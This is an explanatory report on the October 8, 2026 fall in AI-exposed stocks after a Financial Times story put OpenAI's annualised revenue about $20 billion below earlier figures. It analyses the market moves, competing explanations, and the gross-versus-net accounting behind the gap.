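# The fall in AI stocks on October 8, 2026, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below an earlier figure

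## The report and the fall in AI stocks on October 8, 2026

On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the annualised revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was about $20 billion lower than earlier press reports had said. OpenAI is a private company with no listed shares, but shares of chipmakers, cloud companies and data-centre suppliers fell that day. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange and weighted towards large technology companies, lost 1.25%.

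OpenAI was a private company, so it raised money in rounds from investors it chose, at a price negotiated with them. Its last completed round, in March 2026, brought in $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews. By October it was negotiating another round of $30 billion or more, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money. Ordinary investors could not take part in these rounds. In June OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public listing, according to *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差，AI板块遭重创，甲骨文跌逾5%，应用光电跌超10%* (鲍) on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, but it had since postponed the listing until 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic, its closest rival, was also still private but expected to start selling shares to the public as early as November.

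An investor with a view on OpenAI's growth therefore has to trade something else, usually shares in a company that supplies OpenAI or has invested in it. Sherwood News' *OpenAI linked stocks suffer after WSJ reports that the company has missed* (2026) explained an earlier fall, in April 2026, by pointing to OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom, each worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. If OpenAI grows more slowly than it planned, it may not be able to pay for everything it has ordered, and those companies would then lose sales their shareholders were counting on.

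A listed company can get a substantial share of its revenue from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) cites a quarterly filing by Microsoft, a long-standing backer that has OpenAI as both a customer and a partner. Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the three months to September 30, about 11% of its total and more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising. The filing came almost three weeks after the fall, so investors did not have these figures on October 8.

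Shares like these are AI-exposed stocks, meaning their prices depend heavily on how much companies will spend on AI. The group includes firms that hold contracts with OpenAI, as well as makers of memory chips, servers and optical parts, whose orders rise and fall with data centre construction, whoever the final customer is.

The central figure in the story was a run rate, or annualised revenue. A run rate projects a recent stretch of revenue, usually one month's, over a year, so a company that sells $4 billion of services in September has a run rate of $48 billion, whatever it sold in the other eleven months. When a company is growing very fast, its run rate can be far higher than the revenue it has actually earned over a year. Anthropic earned revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the prospectus that 鲍 cites, and reported a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July 2026.

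Investors use run rates because annual totals quickly go out of date when sales multiply within a year, and because private companies such as OpenAI, which has no duty to publish accounts, offer them little else. AI companies that advertise their run rates have no common method for calculating them. Because the monthly figure is multiplied by twelve, a disagreement over $1 billion of September sales becomes a disagreement over $12 billion of run rate. Even so, investors put a great deal of weight on the number. The Financial Times wrote that annualised revenue "is the most important indicator of overall demand for AI", a passage Kiplinger's *OpenAI Revenue Woes Weigh on Tech Stocks* quoted the same day.

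### What the Financial Times reported

OpenAI had told prospective investors that its run rate was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Press reports late that month had put it at roughly $70 billion.

If OpenAI projected both figures from a single month, they correspond to monthly sales of about $4.2 billion and $5.8 billion, a gap of about $1.7 billion. The figures differed largely because only the higher one included the full price of sales of OpenAI's models by cloud partners such as Microsoft.

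The lower figure has good support. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that company officials had given it in a presentation to investors, according to a person who asked not to be named. 鲍 reported that CNBC had confirmed the number and that OpenAI declined to comment. Two days later 杨 gave the same figure, about $50 billion at the end of September, citing people familiar with the company's talks with investors. The $70 billion figure has weaker support. 杨 reported that it came from investors who had tried to work out OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, and that some news outlets then published the result.

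Accounts of the earlier figure differ slightly. Wheatley gives it as $68 billion and dates the reports to two months before, which would be early August. 鲍 and 杨 both give about $70 billion and date the reports to September. September seems more likely, because press reports had put OpenAI's run rate at around $40 billion at the end of July, and a figure of $68 billion is very unlikely to have been widely reported a week or two later. The difference between $68 billion and $70 billion is probably rounding.

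The Financial Times article also said that a shortfall of this size was likely to dent optimism about the growth of demand for AI, so traders got a bearish interpretation along with the number.

### The trading day

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, set a record on Tuesday, October 6, but both it and the Nasdaq Composite fell on Wednesday. Both had already opened lower again on Thursday before the report on OpenAI's revenue came out. Oil prices were jumping that morning, and yields on US government bonds were near their highest in years.

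The story most likely appeared in the afternoon, New York time. Wheatley reports that the indexes opened down, the Financial Times then published the story, and the declines accelerated. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops 0.5% at Close While Dow Holds Flat* (2026) places the acceleration in the afternoon, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges* (2026) describes late-day declines in Nvidia, Micron and Intel after the report. The European exchanges' closing figures came at 11:35 a.m. New York time, with London's main index up 0.37% and Frankfurt's down 0.99%. If the story came out in the afternoon, European investors could not react until Friday, and something else caused the drop in Frankfurt.

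The S&P 500 was down nearly 0.8% at its afternoon low and closed 0.47% lower. Early in the afternoon, President Trump posted that the United States would not attack Iran before the midterm elections, and oil fell from its highs. That should have helped shares, but it came at about the time technology stocks were falling fastest.

At the close, the losses were concentrated in technology. The Nasdaq Composite fell 345.35 points, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies from many industries, rose 51.77 points. More than half of the S&P 500's sectors also rose.

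### The closing moves

The table gives closing figures, with the indexes first and then the shares, from the smallest fall to the largest.

| Index or share | What it is | Move on October 8 | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large US companies | +0.1%, to 51,231.64 | Xinhua |
| S&P 500 | About 500 large US companies | −0.47%, to 7,765.36 | Xinhua |
| Nasdaq Composite | Nearly all shares listed on Nasdaq | −1.25%, to 27,193.34 | Xinhua |
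| Nasdaq-100 | The 100 largest non-financial companies on Nasdaq | about −1.4% | 杨 |
| Chip index | Large chipmakers | about −3.4% | 杨 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −2.9% | Kiplinger |
| AMD | AI chips and processors | −3.9% | Kiplinger |
| Broadcom | Custom AI chips and networking | about −4% | Wheatley |
| Micron | Memory chips | −4.8% | Kiplinger |
| Super Micro Computer | Servers | nearly −5% | Wheatley |
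| Intel | Processors | −5.3% | Wheatley |
| Oracle | Software and cloud computing | −5.5% | Wheatley |
| Nebius | Cloud computing for AI | more than −7% | 鲍 |
| Iren | Data centres | −7.8% | 24/7 Wall St. |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing for AI | −7.9% | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Astera Labs | Chips that connect parts of AI servers | −9.4% | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Coherent | Optical parts for data centres | −9.5% or −9.6% | 24/7 Wall St., 鲍 |
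| Applied Optoelectronics | Optical parts for data centres | −13% or −14.1% | 鲍, 24/7 Wall St. |

Reporters chose most of these shares because they had fallen sharply. Applied Optoelectronics, Coherent, Astera Labs, CoreWeave and Iren were the five worst performers on the list of big movers that 24/7 Wall St. published after the close. An average of the shares in the table would therefore overstate the fall in AI-exposed stocks as a group. The chip index is a fairer measure because its members were chosen before that day. It still lost 3.4%, nearly three times as much as the Nasdaq Composite and about seven times as much as the S&P 500.

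The largest companies' shares fell least in percentage terms. Nvidia fell 2.9%, while the small optical suppliers fell 10% or more. Contracts with OpenAI alone do not explain this pattern, because Nvidia has a large one. Nvidia has a far greater weight in the indexes than any of the small suppliers, so its fall lowered the Nasdaq Composite more than the steeper fall of a company like Applied Optoelectronics.

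A few of the published figures conflict. 24/7 Wall St. reported the Nasdaq Composite down 1.31%, the S&P 500 down 0.51% and the Dow flat in a bulletin stamped 4:00 p.m., when regular trading ends. Those figures appear to be from just before the exchanges finished calculating the official closes, which Xinhua gives. 鲍 reports "the Nasdaq" down 1.4%, which matches the Nasdaq-100, not the Composite. Daily market reports often confuse the two indexes, which share a name and many of their largest members. The larger loss reported for Applied Optoelectronics is probably the better figure because it is supported by a price, $105.33 at 4:11 p.m.

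Market coverage also often mentions QQQ, a fund run by the asset manager Invesco. QQQ holds the shares that make up the Nasdaq-100, and investors trade it on the exchange like a single stock. The index itself is only a calculation, and Invesco's *ETF QQQ quarterly outlook report* (2026) notes that nobody can invest in an index. Because QQQ tracks the Nasdaq-100 closely, a holder of the fund should have lost about 1.4% on October 8.

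### How large the fall was

October 8 was the Nasdaq Composite's worst day since the middle of August, Wheatley reported. The loss was notable but far from a crash. The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 had both set records earlier that week, and Kiplinger noted that they were still close to those records after two days of losses.

QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, returned 0.53% in the third quarter, while the S&P 500 returned 2.30%. On October 8, the Nasdaq-100 lost more than twice QQQ's gain for the quarter. Most of the climb to the October record had come in the first days of the month or earlier in the year, so holders of large technology shares had little profit from the summer to offset the loss.

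Futures on US technology shares rebounded on the morning of Friday, October 9, before the New York exchanges opened, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026). Futures are contracts on the later level of an index. They trade while the stock exchange is closed, so they give an early sign of how investors have taken the previous day's news.

Larger falls followed within two weeks. On October 14 the Nasdaq Composite lost 1.9% after a report showed that inflation had sped up (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026*, 2026). The S&P 500 also fell that day, its fifth loss in the six trading days since its record. On October 22 another slump in AI stocks took the Nasdaq down 2.6% (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026), about double its loss on the day of the OpenAI story.

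## Three readings of the fall

Investors and journalists explained the fall of October 8 in three ways. The first explanation is that AI share prices depend on the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a lower figure from either company was bound to hurt them. The second is that investors overreacted, mistaking a different way of counting OpenAI's sales for a drop in demand. The third is that oil prices and bond yields had already left shares vulnerable, and the report set off a fall that other bad news might have set off instead. Few commentators held only one of these views.

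### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

This reading began with the Financial Times. The newspaper treated annualised revenue as an indicator of AI demand and, according to 鲍, also wrote that the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic directly support decisions to build AI infrastructure and the valuations of listed shares. In a short piece for the news site Semafor, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, Rao (2026) also treated OpenAI's figures as a guide to the underlying demand for advanced models.

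Two private companies can affect AI stocks this much because their revenue comes from the people and businesses that use the models. It is therefore better evidence than Nvidia's revenue of whether anyone will pay for what the data centres produce. Nvidia's revenue shows how many chips its customers are buying, but those customers order ahead of demand and may be wrong about it. In 金融界's *AI鬼故事”再现？* (2026), a Chinese market report, analysts asked whether the demand behind hundreds of billions of dollars of planned infrastructure can last if a leading AI company earns less than the market had believed.

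OpenAI also has to pay for what it has ordered. Fortune (2026) put its planned spending on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, at up to $600 billion by 2030. 鲍 cites an expected cumulative loss of about $280 billion by the same year. A company losing that much pays its suppliers partly with money from new investors, who consider its growth when deciding how much to invest. A lower run rate could therefore hurt Oracle or CoreWeave even if no customer had stopped using ChatGPT.

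Lisa Abramowicz of Bloomberg applied the argument to the wider market, pointing to how leveraged technology shares are to OpenAI and Anthropic. Leverage here means that a modest change in either company's outlook moves the share prices of many others. Ross Mayfield, an investment strategist at the US financial firm Baird, spoke of tremors through related industries, which would include makers of optical parts and memory chips as well as OpenAI's own suppliers.

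The same explanation appeared again two months later. AI stocks fell on December 4 after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter revenue targets, and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* said the numbers had "revived demand concerns". But the OpenAI report may not have been the only cause. Nvidia weighed most heavily on the market that day, and Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also mentions a report that the chipmaker might delay a quarterly filing.

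### Overreaction to a change of accounting basis

The argument that the fall was an overreaction consists of two separate claims. The first is that the $50 billion figure contained little bad news about OpenAI. The second is that bad news about OpenAI isn't necessarily bad news for the companies that sell AI hardware.

The accounting supports the first claim. Mills (2026) confirmed in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to match Anthropic's method. Mills was writing for Axios, one of the outlets that had published the figure. If investors watch run rates to measure demand for AI, the full price customers pay is arguably the better measure, and the change of accounting method alone did not lower it.

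OpenAI was also still growing quickly. In the same presentation, according to Wheatley, it told investors that its run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, and that the run rate of its business with companies had grown 107%. Growth of 77% to just under $50 billion implies a run rate of about $28 billion at the end of June. By early Friday, October 9, OpenAI had also forecast that its run rate would reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. If it calculated the run rate the same way as before, that meant growth of about 40% in three months.

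A German market report, *Dow Jones-Futures erholen sich, da der Umsatz-Ausblick von OpenAI den Tech-Abverkauf beruhigt* (2026), linked Friday's recovery in US stock futures to that forecast. The recovery fits the view that investors had overreacted, but it fits the dependence reading equally well, with share prices following OpenAI's numbers down on Thursday and up on Friday.

It is also unclear how far investors misunderstood the figure. 金融界 wrote that the accounting explanation had limited the losses. If so, some investors understood it before the close. Others may not have seen it in time, because Axios published Mills's article at 3:50 p.m. in New York, ten minutes before regular trading ended, though other outlets may have carried the explanation sooner.

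The second claim, that AI demand is wider than OpenAI, had well-known defenders, but they were responding to an earlier fall in AI stocks, in April 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed targets for users and revenue. Their arguments apply to October only by extension. Gene Munster, managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, told Fortune (2026) that the reaction was "an example of over-analyzing", because OpenAI was still growing and AI was still at an early stage. Axios' *AI investors stay bullish after OpenAI revenue miss* (2026) quoted two more. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said that one negative newspaper article was no reason to slow down. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, said that people selling because they expected AI to implode would be disappointed. All three invest for a living or advise people who do, so they had some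 reason to play down the fall.

Malek's firm, Siebert, published the most detailed version of the argument in *Wall Street Misread the OpenAI Story*, which compared OpenAI with Anthropic over fifteen months. OpenAI's revenue run rate had risen from roughly $20 billion to $25 billion, while Anthropic's had grown about forty times faster in percentage terms. Among companies buying AI for programming, Anthropic's Claude had more than half the market and OpenAI had roughly 20%. Siebert concluded that OpenAI was losing customers to a better product, and called this "a very different animal" from weakening demand for AI.

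Which of these is happening matters for chipmakers. A company that moves its programmers from OpenAI's models to Claude still needs processors, memory and network equipment in a data centre. If the work goes to Anthropic or Google, the industry as a whole may sell about as much hardware as before. But individual suppliers could still lose. Oracle has a large contract with OpenAI, and Google runs much of its AI on chips it designs itself.

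A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) on May 1 argued that OpenAI's trouble in carrying out its plans "shouldn't be allowed to speak for the sector as a whole". It accepted that investors do treat OpenAI as a guide to the industry, and found this understandable given circular financing, in which suppliers invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on their products. The column thus agrees with the dependence reading about how investors behave, but not that they are right to behave this way.

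The April argument does not depend on the October accounting explanation. Siebert's point about rivals would still apply if OpenAI had really lost $20 billion of annualised sales. If the whole difference came from how revenue was counted, no sales had moved to a rival, and the substitution argument is not needed to explain the gap.

### A market already under pressure

Several reports on the trading day gave other causes more prominence than OpenAI. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mostly Lower On Spike In Oil Prices* (2026) put oil ahead of OpenAI in its headline, and Xinhua's headline named only oil. Kiplinger named OpenAI in its headline, but its first paragraph began with high Treasury yields and rising oil prices before adding that a sell-off in technology "didn't help".

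Rising oil prices put considerable pressure on stocks. According to 凤凰网's *AI股集体下跌，纳指跌1.25%；油价和收益率施压* (2026), Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose 4.07% to $104.28 a barrel after a report that the United States was preparing large-scale bombing in the Middle East. Expensive energy keeps inflation high, and investors feared that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise interest rates further in response. Yields on 10-year and 30-year US government bonds had both reached 24-year highs that week.

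Higher yields reduce share values most for companies whose profits lie far in the future. At an interest rate of 4%, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $68 today. At 5.2%, close to the 10-year yield on October 8, it is worth about $60, before any allowance for risk. The same change takes only about $1 off the value of $100 due next year. Buyers of AI shares are often paying for growth many years away, so those shares are more sensitive to yields than shares in a restaurant chain with steady earnings.

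Yields fell on October 8, however, so a rise in yields that day cannot explain the losses. The 10-year yield ended the day 0.05 percentage points lower, at 5.227%, after a solid auction of 30-year bonds. The fragile-market reading instead depends on the claim that weeks of high yields had left investors with little reason to hold on to expensive shares once they heard something worrying.

Wheatley notes that many people were also questioning, before the report, whether demand could justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 6, the research firm New Constructs estimated that Anthropic was worth only about $150 billion, 鲍 reports, when expectations in August had run as high as $2 trillion. That estimate is extreme, but investors heard it two days before the news about OpenAI's revenue.

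Mayfield gave the clearest account of how yields could do this. He thought that inflation driven mainly by energy had changed the Federal Reserve's position and, to a large extent, long-term bond yields, and that even a small further rise in those yields would weigh more noticeably on shares. He expected yields to fall substantially if a firm agreement between the United States and Iran took oil from $90 a barrel to $70, and otherwise to settle somewhere between 5% and 6%.

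Mayfield partly supports two of the readings. His remarks on related industries and on how much the market depends on AI stocks fit the dependence reading. His remarks on oil and yields fit this one, but he did not go as far as saying that the market was ready to fall. He thought further rises in yields would hurt, yet he considered the stock market resilient overall, citing that week's records.

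His two concerns are connected. A market is narrow when a small number of large companies account for most of its gains. Many funds then hold the same shares, and if their managers are already nervous about interest rates, one piece of bad news about AI can lead them all to sell at once. In that case, the report determined when shares fell and which ones people sold first, but the size of the fall depended on how nervous investors already were.

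### Where the readings disagree

The three readings predict different answers to four questions. One question uses the abnormal return, which is a share's move minus the move predicted from the overall market.

| Question | Dependence | Overreaction | Fragile market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the $50 billion figure bad news? | Yes. It lowered the best available measure of AI demand, or made OpenAI less able to pay its suppliers. | No, or hardly. Customers were paying as much as before, and OpenAI was growing fast. | It need not have been. An ambiguous headline was enough. |
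| How does OpenAI's revenue reach listed companies? | Through large contracts and investments that other customers could not quickly replace. The companies most exposed to OpenAI should fall most. | Weakly for the industry as a whole, because rivals that win OpenAI's customers need hardware too. | Mostly through investors' portfolios. Widely held, volatile shares should fall most, with or without an OpenAI contract. |
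| How much of the fall does the report explain? | Most of it. AI-exposed stocks should show large negative abnormal returns that begin after the report and last. | Most of it at first. The abnormal returns should largely reverse once investors understand the accounting. | A smaller part. Much of the loss should come before the report or match the usual response to oil and yields. |
| Has the market reacted the same way at other times? | Yes, in both directions: down on weak news from OpenAI or Anthropic and up on strong news. | Falls after alarming reports about OpenAI should be followed by recoveries, and good news from its rivals should offset them. | It depends on the state of the market. Similar news should do little in calm weeks, and news unrelated to AI should cause falls as large. |

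The first question only partly separates the readings. If the figure was harmless, that would count against the view that shares fell because AI demand had weakened. It would still be compatible with the dependence reading, because investors who depend on OpenAI's numbers can be frightened by a number they have misunderstood. The dependence and overreaction readings both hold that the report moved prices, but they differ over whether it should have.

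A recovery in the following days is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI published its forecast of $70 billion or more before the New York exchanges opened on Friday. Investors could have bought because of the forecast, because they had reconsidered the old figure, or both. Recoveries after other reports about OpenAI would be better evidence of overreaction if the company had released no good news before prices recovered.

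## Whether the $50 billion figure was bad news

The report was bad news for anyone who had believed OpenAI itself was bringing in $70 billion a year, because it meant the company had almost 30% less revenue to pay its suppliers with. It was much weaker evidence about demand for AI, because OpenAI's customers had not cut their spending and its sales were growing at least as fast as the September reports had said. But the accounting difference probably doesn't explain the whole $20 billion. Part of the $70 billion seems to have come from counting one month's growth twice, so no customer ever paid it.

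### Two ways to record the same sale

Mills explained the accounting with an example from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $16. An AI company that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and $16 of expenses. One that reports net revenue records $84 of revenue. Both companies end up with $84 and the same profit, but reported revenue is 19% higher under the gross method.

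Under US accounting rules, the method depends on whether the company is the principal or the agent in the sale. A principal controls the service before the customer receives it and is responsible for delivering it, so it records the full price. An agent arranges for someone else to provide the service and records only its own share. A shop that buys shoes and resells them is a principal, while a website that books hotel rooms for a commission is usually an agent.

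Sales of AI models through a cloud service are harder to classify, because one company makes the model and another may run it and bill the customer. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI both comply with the rules, but Anthropic considers itself the principal when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells its models, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to customers of its cloud service, Azure.

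According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, when OpenAI's run rate was around $25 billion, the company received 20% of Azure's sales of OpenAI models and counted only that share as revenue. On a $100 sale, it recorded $20, while Anthropic's method would have recorded $100. The two companies calculated run rate in almost the same way, by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, so that step can't have produced a large difference.

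OpenAI also paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reported its run rate without subtracting that payment, so the $50 billion includes Microsoft's share. At 20%, that share would be about $10 billion a year, although the investment research site Sacra says a renegotiated agreement caps the payments and ends them in 2030.

### How $40 billion became $70 billion

The higher figure first appeared on September 29, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. The article didn't mention cloud partners or any adjustment for them. Dividing $70 billion by 1.7 gives a starting point of about $41 billion. This is close to the figure of more than $40 billion that Bloomberg published on August 13 and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) repeated.

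The starting point also changed on October 8. According to 鲍, the documents OpenAI had given investors put its run rate at about $30 billion at the end of July, rather than about $40 billion. The reports gave third-quarter growth as either 70% or 77%. Applying either rate to the two starting points roughly reproduces the two September figures.

| Starting run rate | After growth of 70% | After growth of 77% |
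|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, as reported in August | $68 billion | $70.8 billion |
| $30 billion, from OpenAI's documents | $51 billion | $53.1 billion |

Most of the $20 billion gap in September came from a $10 billion gap that already existed in the summer and then grew with sales. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, explains that the summer gap arose because the August figure included revenue that OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, when the two companies updated their agreement.

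The results in the second row are slightly too high, since OpenAI said it was still approaching $50 billion. This is probably because they count July's growth twice. The growth rates run from the end of June to the end of September, but the $30 billion they are multiplied by is the figure for the end of July, which already includes a month of that growth.

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue allows a check that avoids the problem. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) reported in August that it was $6.7 billion, up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter. If sales rose steadily through the spring, they reached about $2.36 billion in June, an annual run rate of about $28 billion. Growth of 77% would bring that to about $50 billion, so the second-quarter revenue fits the lower figure closely.

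The $70 billion figure has the same problem with dates, and the error there may be large, depending on how fast OpenAI grew in July. A rise from $28 billion at the end of June to $30 billion at the end of July is growth of only 7%. Removing that growth from the August figure turns $40 billion at the end of July into about $37 billion at the end of June, which grows to between $64 billion and $66 billion by the end of September.

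Other evidence suggests that July was much stronger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that the run rate had risen by more than 20% that month, according to the Bloomberg report that PYMNTS cites. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told staff that annualised recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter (Quartz, 2026). An annualised figure will nearly always exceed a quarter's sales, so Friar probably meant that OpenAI had added more to its run rate in July than in the previous three months combined, which would fit Brockman's number.

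If growth in July was 20%, the August figure implies only $33 billion at the end of June and between $57 billion and $59 billion at the end of September. In that case, more than $10 billion of the reported $70 billion was an error, and would have been one under Anthropic's accounting too. The two accounts of July don't fully agree, though rounding may explain some of the difference, since "about $30 billion" could mean $33 billion or $34 billion.

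### Whether partner sales can account for the gap

The people who explained the discrepancy to reporters attributed it mainly to partner sales. To see what that would require, let P be the full price of a year's partner sales and s the share of it that OpenAI records as revenue. Gross revenue includes all of P and net revenue includes only sP, so the gap between them is (1 − s)P.

The size of the gap depends mostly on s. If partner sales were $20 billion, the gap would be $4 billion with a share of 80% and $16 billion with a share of 20%. The table shows how large partner sales would have to be to produce a $20 billion gap when OpenAI's net run rate is $50 billion.

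| Share OpenAI records | Partner sales needed | Amount OpenAI records from them | OpenAI's direct sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as on Azure since about April | $20 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| 20%, the earlier Azure terms | $25 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 84%, the share Anthropic keeps | $125 billion | $105 billion | Impossible |

The accounting explanation works only if OpenAI records little or nothing from its partners' sales, which appears to be the case. The accounting could therefore in principle explain the whole gap. But that would require partners to be selling OpenAI's models at a rate of $20 billion or more a year, at least 40% of OpenAI's own run rate.

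No figure for Azure's 2026 sales of OpenAI's models has been made public, but an older report allows a rough estimate. When OpenAI's run rate was $3.4 billion, The Information reported that OpenAI's cut of Azure's sales made up 5% of it, or about $170 million. If the cut was already 20%, Azure was selling about $850 million of OpenAI's models a year, a quarter of OpenAI's run rate. The same proportion of $50 billion would be $12.5 billion, which is well short of $20 billion but within the range of $7 billion to $16 billion that remains once July's growth is counted only once.

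Partners may account for a larger share of sales now, because business customers often buy through a cloud provider they already use, and OpenAI's business sales were growing faster than its other sales. Amazon also sells OpenAI's models. Still, a mixture of causes fits the numbers better than accounting alone, with perhaps $12 billion of the difference coming from partner sales and most of the rest from the double counting.

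It is also unclear exactly what the August figure included. If it contained only the 20% cut that OpenAI used to receive, and that cut made up the $10 billion difference in July, Azure would have been selling $50 billion of OpenAI's models a year. That is hard to believe, because it was more than OpenAI's entire run rate at the time. The figure more likely included the full price of those sales, or close to it.

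Investors who tried to convert the two companies' figures to a common basis had the same difficulty and concluded that too little information was available to do it accurately, according to a Bloomberg article of October 10 that 董 relayed in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's figures are easier to convert because the share its partners keep is public. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that Anthropic pays cloud partners about 16% of sales made through them and that these sales were half of its revenue in 2025. The payments therefore came to about 8% of revenue. If the proportions were the same in July 2026, Anthropic's $65 billion run rate would fall by $5.2 billion on a net basis, to just under $60 billion. In early September, a source familiar with Anthropic's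 finances had given Axios an estimated reduction of 6% to 10%.

Switching to net accounting therefore probably removes less revenue from Anthropic than from OpenAI, even though Anthropic is the larger company. Anthropic keeps 84 cents of each dollar its partners collect, so the switch removes only their 16-cent commission. OpenAI used to keep 20 cents of each dollar that customers spent on its models through Azure, and it now seems to keep nothing, so the switch removes most or all of those sales from its revenue.

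This makes OpenAI's position against Anthropic look worse than it did in September. Axios had calculated that Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead after switching to net revenue, but Axios was comparing Anthropic's reduced figure with $40 billion for OpenAI, which apparently still included Azure sales. With OpenAI at $30 billion, Anthropic's lead in July was between $28 billion and $31 billion, and its run rate was about twice OpenAI's.

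Other analysts had also relied on the August figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, said that OpenAI's run rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, and put the two companies' combined run rate at $105 billion. If OpenAI's run rate is $30 billion instead, it grew about 2.3-fold over the year, and the combined figure is $95 billion. That is still extremely fast growth, and the reduction of about a tenth in the combined figure is a fair measure of how much the correction should change estimates of AI demand. The reduction is partly due to a change of method, since the lower figure leaves out Azure sales that customers did pay for.

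### Who produced the higher figure

Reporters disagree about whether OpenAI gave investors the $70 billion figure. Reuters wrote that the company had indicated to investors at a separate event that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion. The Financial Times wrote that the number came from OpenAI's investors trying to compare the company with Anthropic, and a source familiar with the documents told CNN that the figure had not come from OpenAI. According to Dina, who collected these accounts, The Information reported that one unnamed investor made the estimate after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September.

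The last version explains the most. An investor who heard "70%" and applied that growth rate to the $40 billion in the August press reports would get $68 billion. Nobody would have needed to estimate partner sales, because the $40 billion already included them. This version also partly reconciles the other accounts, since someone at the meeting could have come away thinking that OpenAI had indicated a figure near $70 billion when Friar had given only the growth rate.

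Mills reported a deliberate attempt to match Anthropic's method, which suggests a more careful calculation than the one this explanation assumes, multiplying a number from the newspapers. All of the sources are anonymous, and people close to OpenAI had a reason to say that somebody else had produced a number the company could no longer support.

Even if an investor calculated the earlier, more flattering figure, OpenAI did not correct it when it appeared. The company was negotiating to raise money during the nine days between the first report and the Financial Times article, and The Information reported that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier figures.

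Wheatley wrongly dates the higher figure to August. The linked source, a SiliconANGLE article from August 18, does not contain the figure, and an estimate based on growth up to the end of September could hardly have existed by then.

### What was new on October 8

On September 29, Mills had already reported growth of more than 70% overall and more than 100% in sales to businesses. The rates in the investor presentation, 77% and 107%, were slightly better. Some readers may have missed the improvement, because 鲍 described both rates as growth over the previous year. That can't be right, because OpenAI's run rate had been about $13 billion in August 2025, and 77% growth from there would give only $23 billion.

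The level of revenue was new to most people, though a careful reader could have estimated it. Second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion had been public since August, and the 70% growth figure had been public since September. Together they give a run rate of about $48 billion on the basis OpenAI uses in its own accounts. An investor who had done this calculation learned almost nothing from the Financial Times. But the September article gave no sign that its number was on a different basis from OpenAI's accounts, so an investor could reasonably have taken the headline at face value and then learned from the Financial Times that OpenAI had far less money coming in than it had seemed to.

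OpenAI's forecast for the whole year also supports the $50 billion figure. The company reportedly expected about $35 billion of actual revenue in 2026. It had earned $12.4 billion in the first half, and steady growth to a run rate of $50 billion in September would have brought in roughly $10.5 billion in the third quarter. A fourth quarter with no growth would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $35.4 billion. If the run rate had been $70 billion in September, the total would have passed $40 billion. The forecast looks low even for a $50 billion run rate. It leaves no room for growth after September, although OpenAI was telling investors it expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Either the forecast was cautious or the run rate overstates the revenue that OpenAI's accounts will show for recent months.

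Investors also learned that they could not trust the numbers they had been using, which may have been the worst of the news. Within ten days, reports of OpenAI's September run rate differed by $20 billion, and the company's figure for July turned out to be $10 billion below the one in the press. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that either gross or net revenue is acceptable in principle if a company uses it consistently and gives investors as much clarity as possible. OpenAI may have been consistent, but it had not given investors that clarity.

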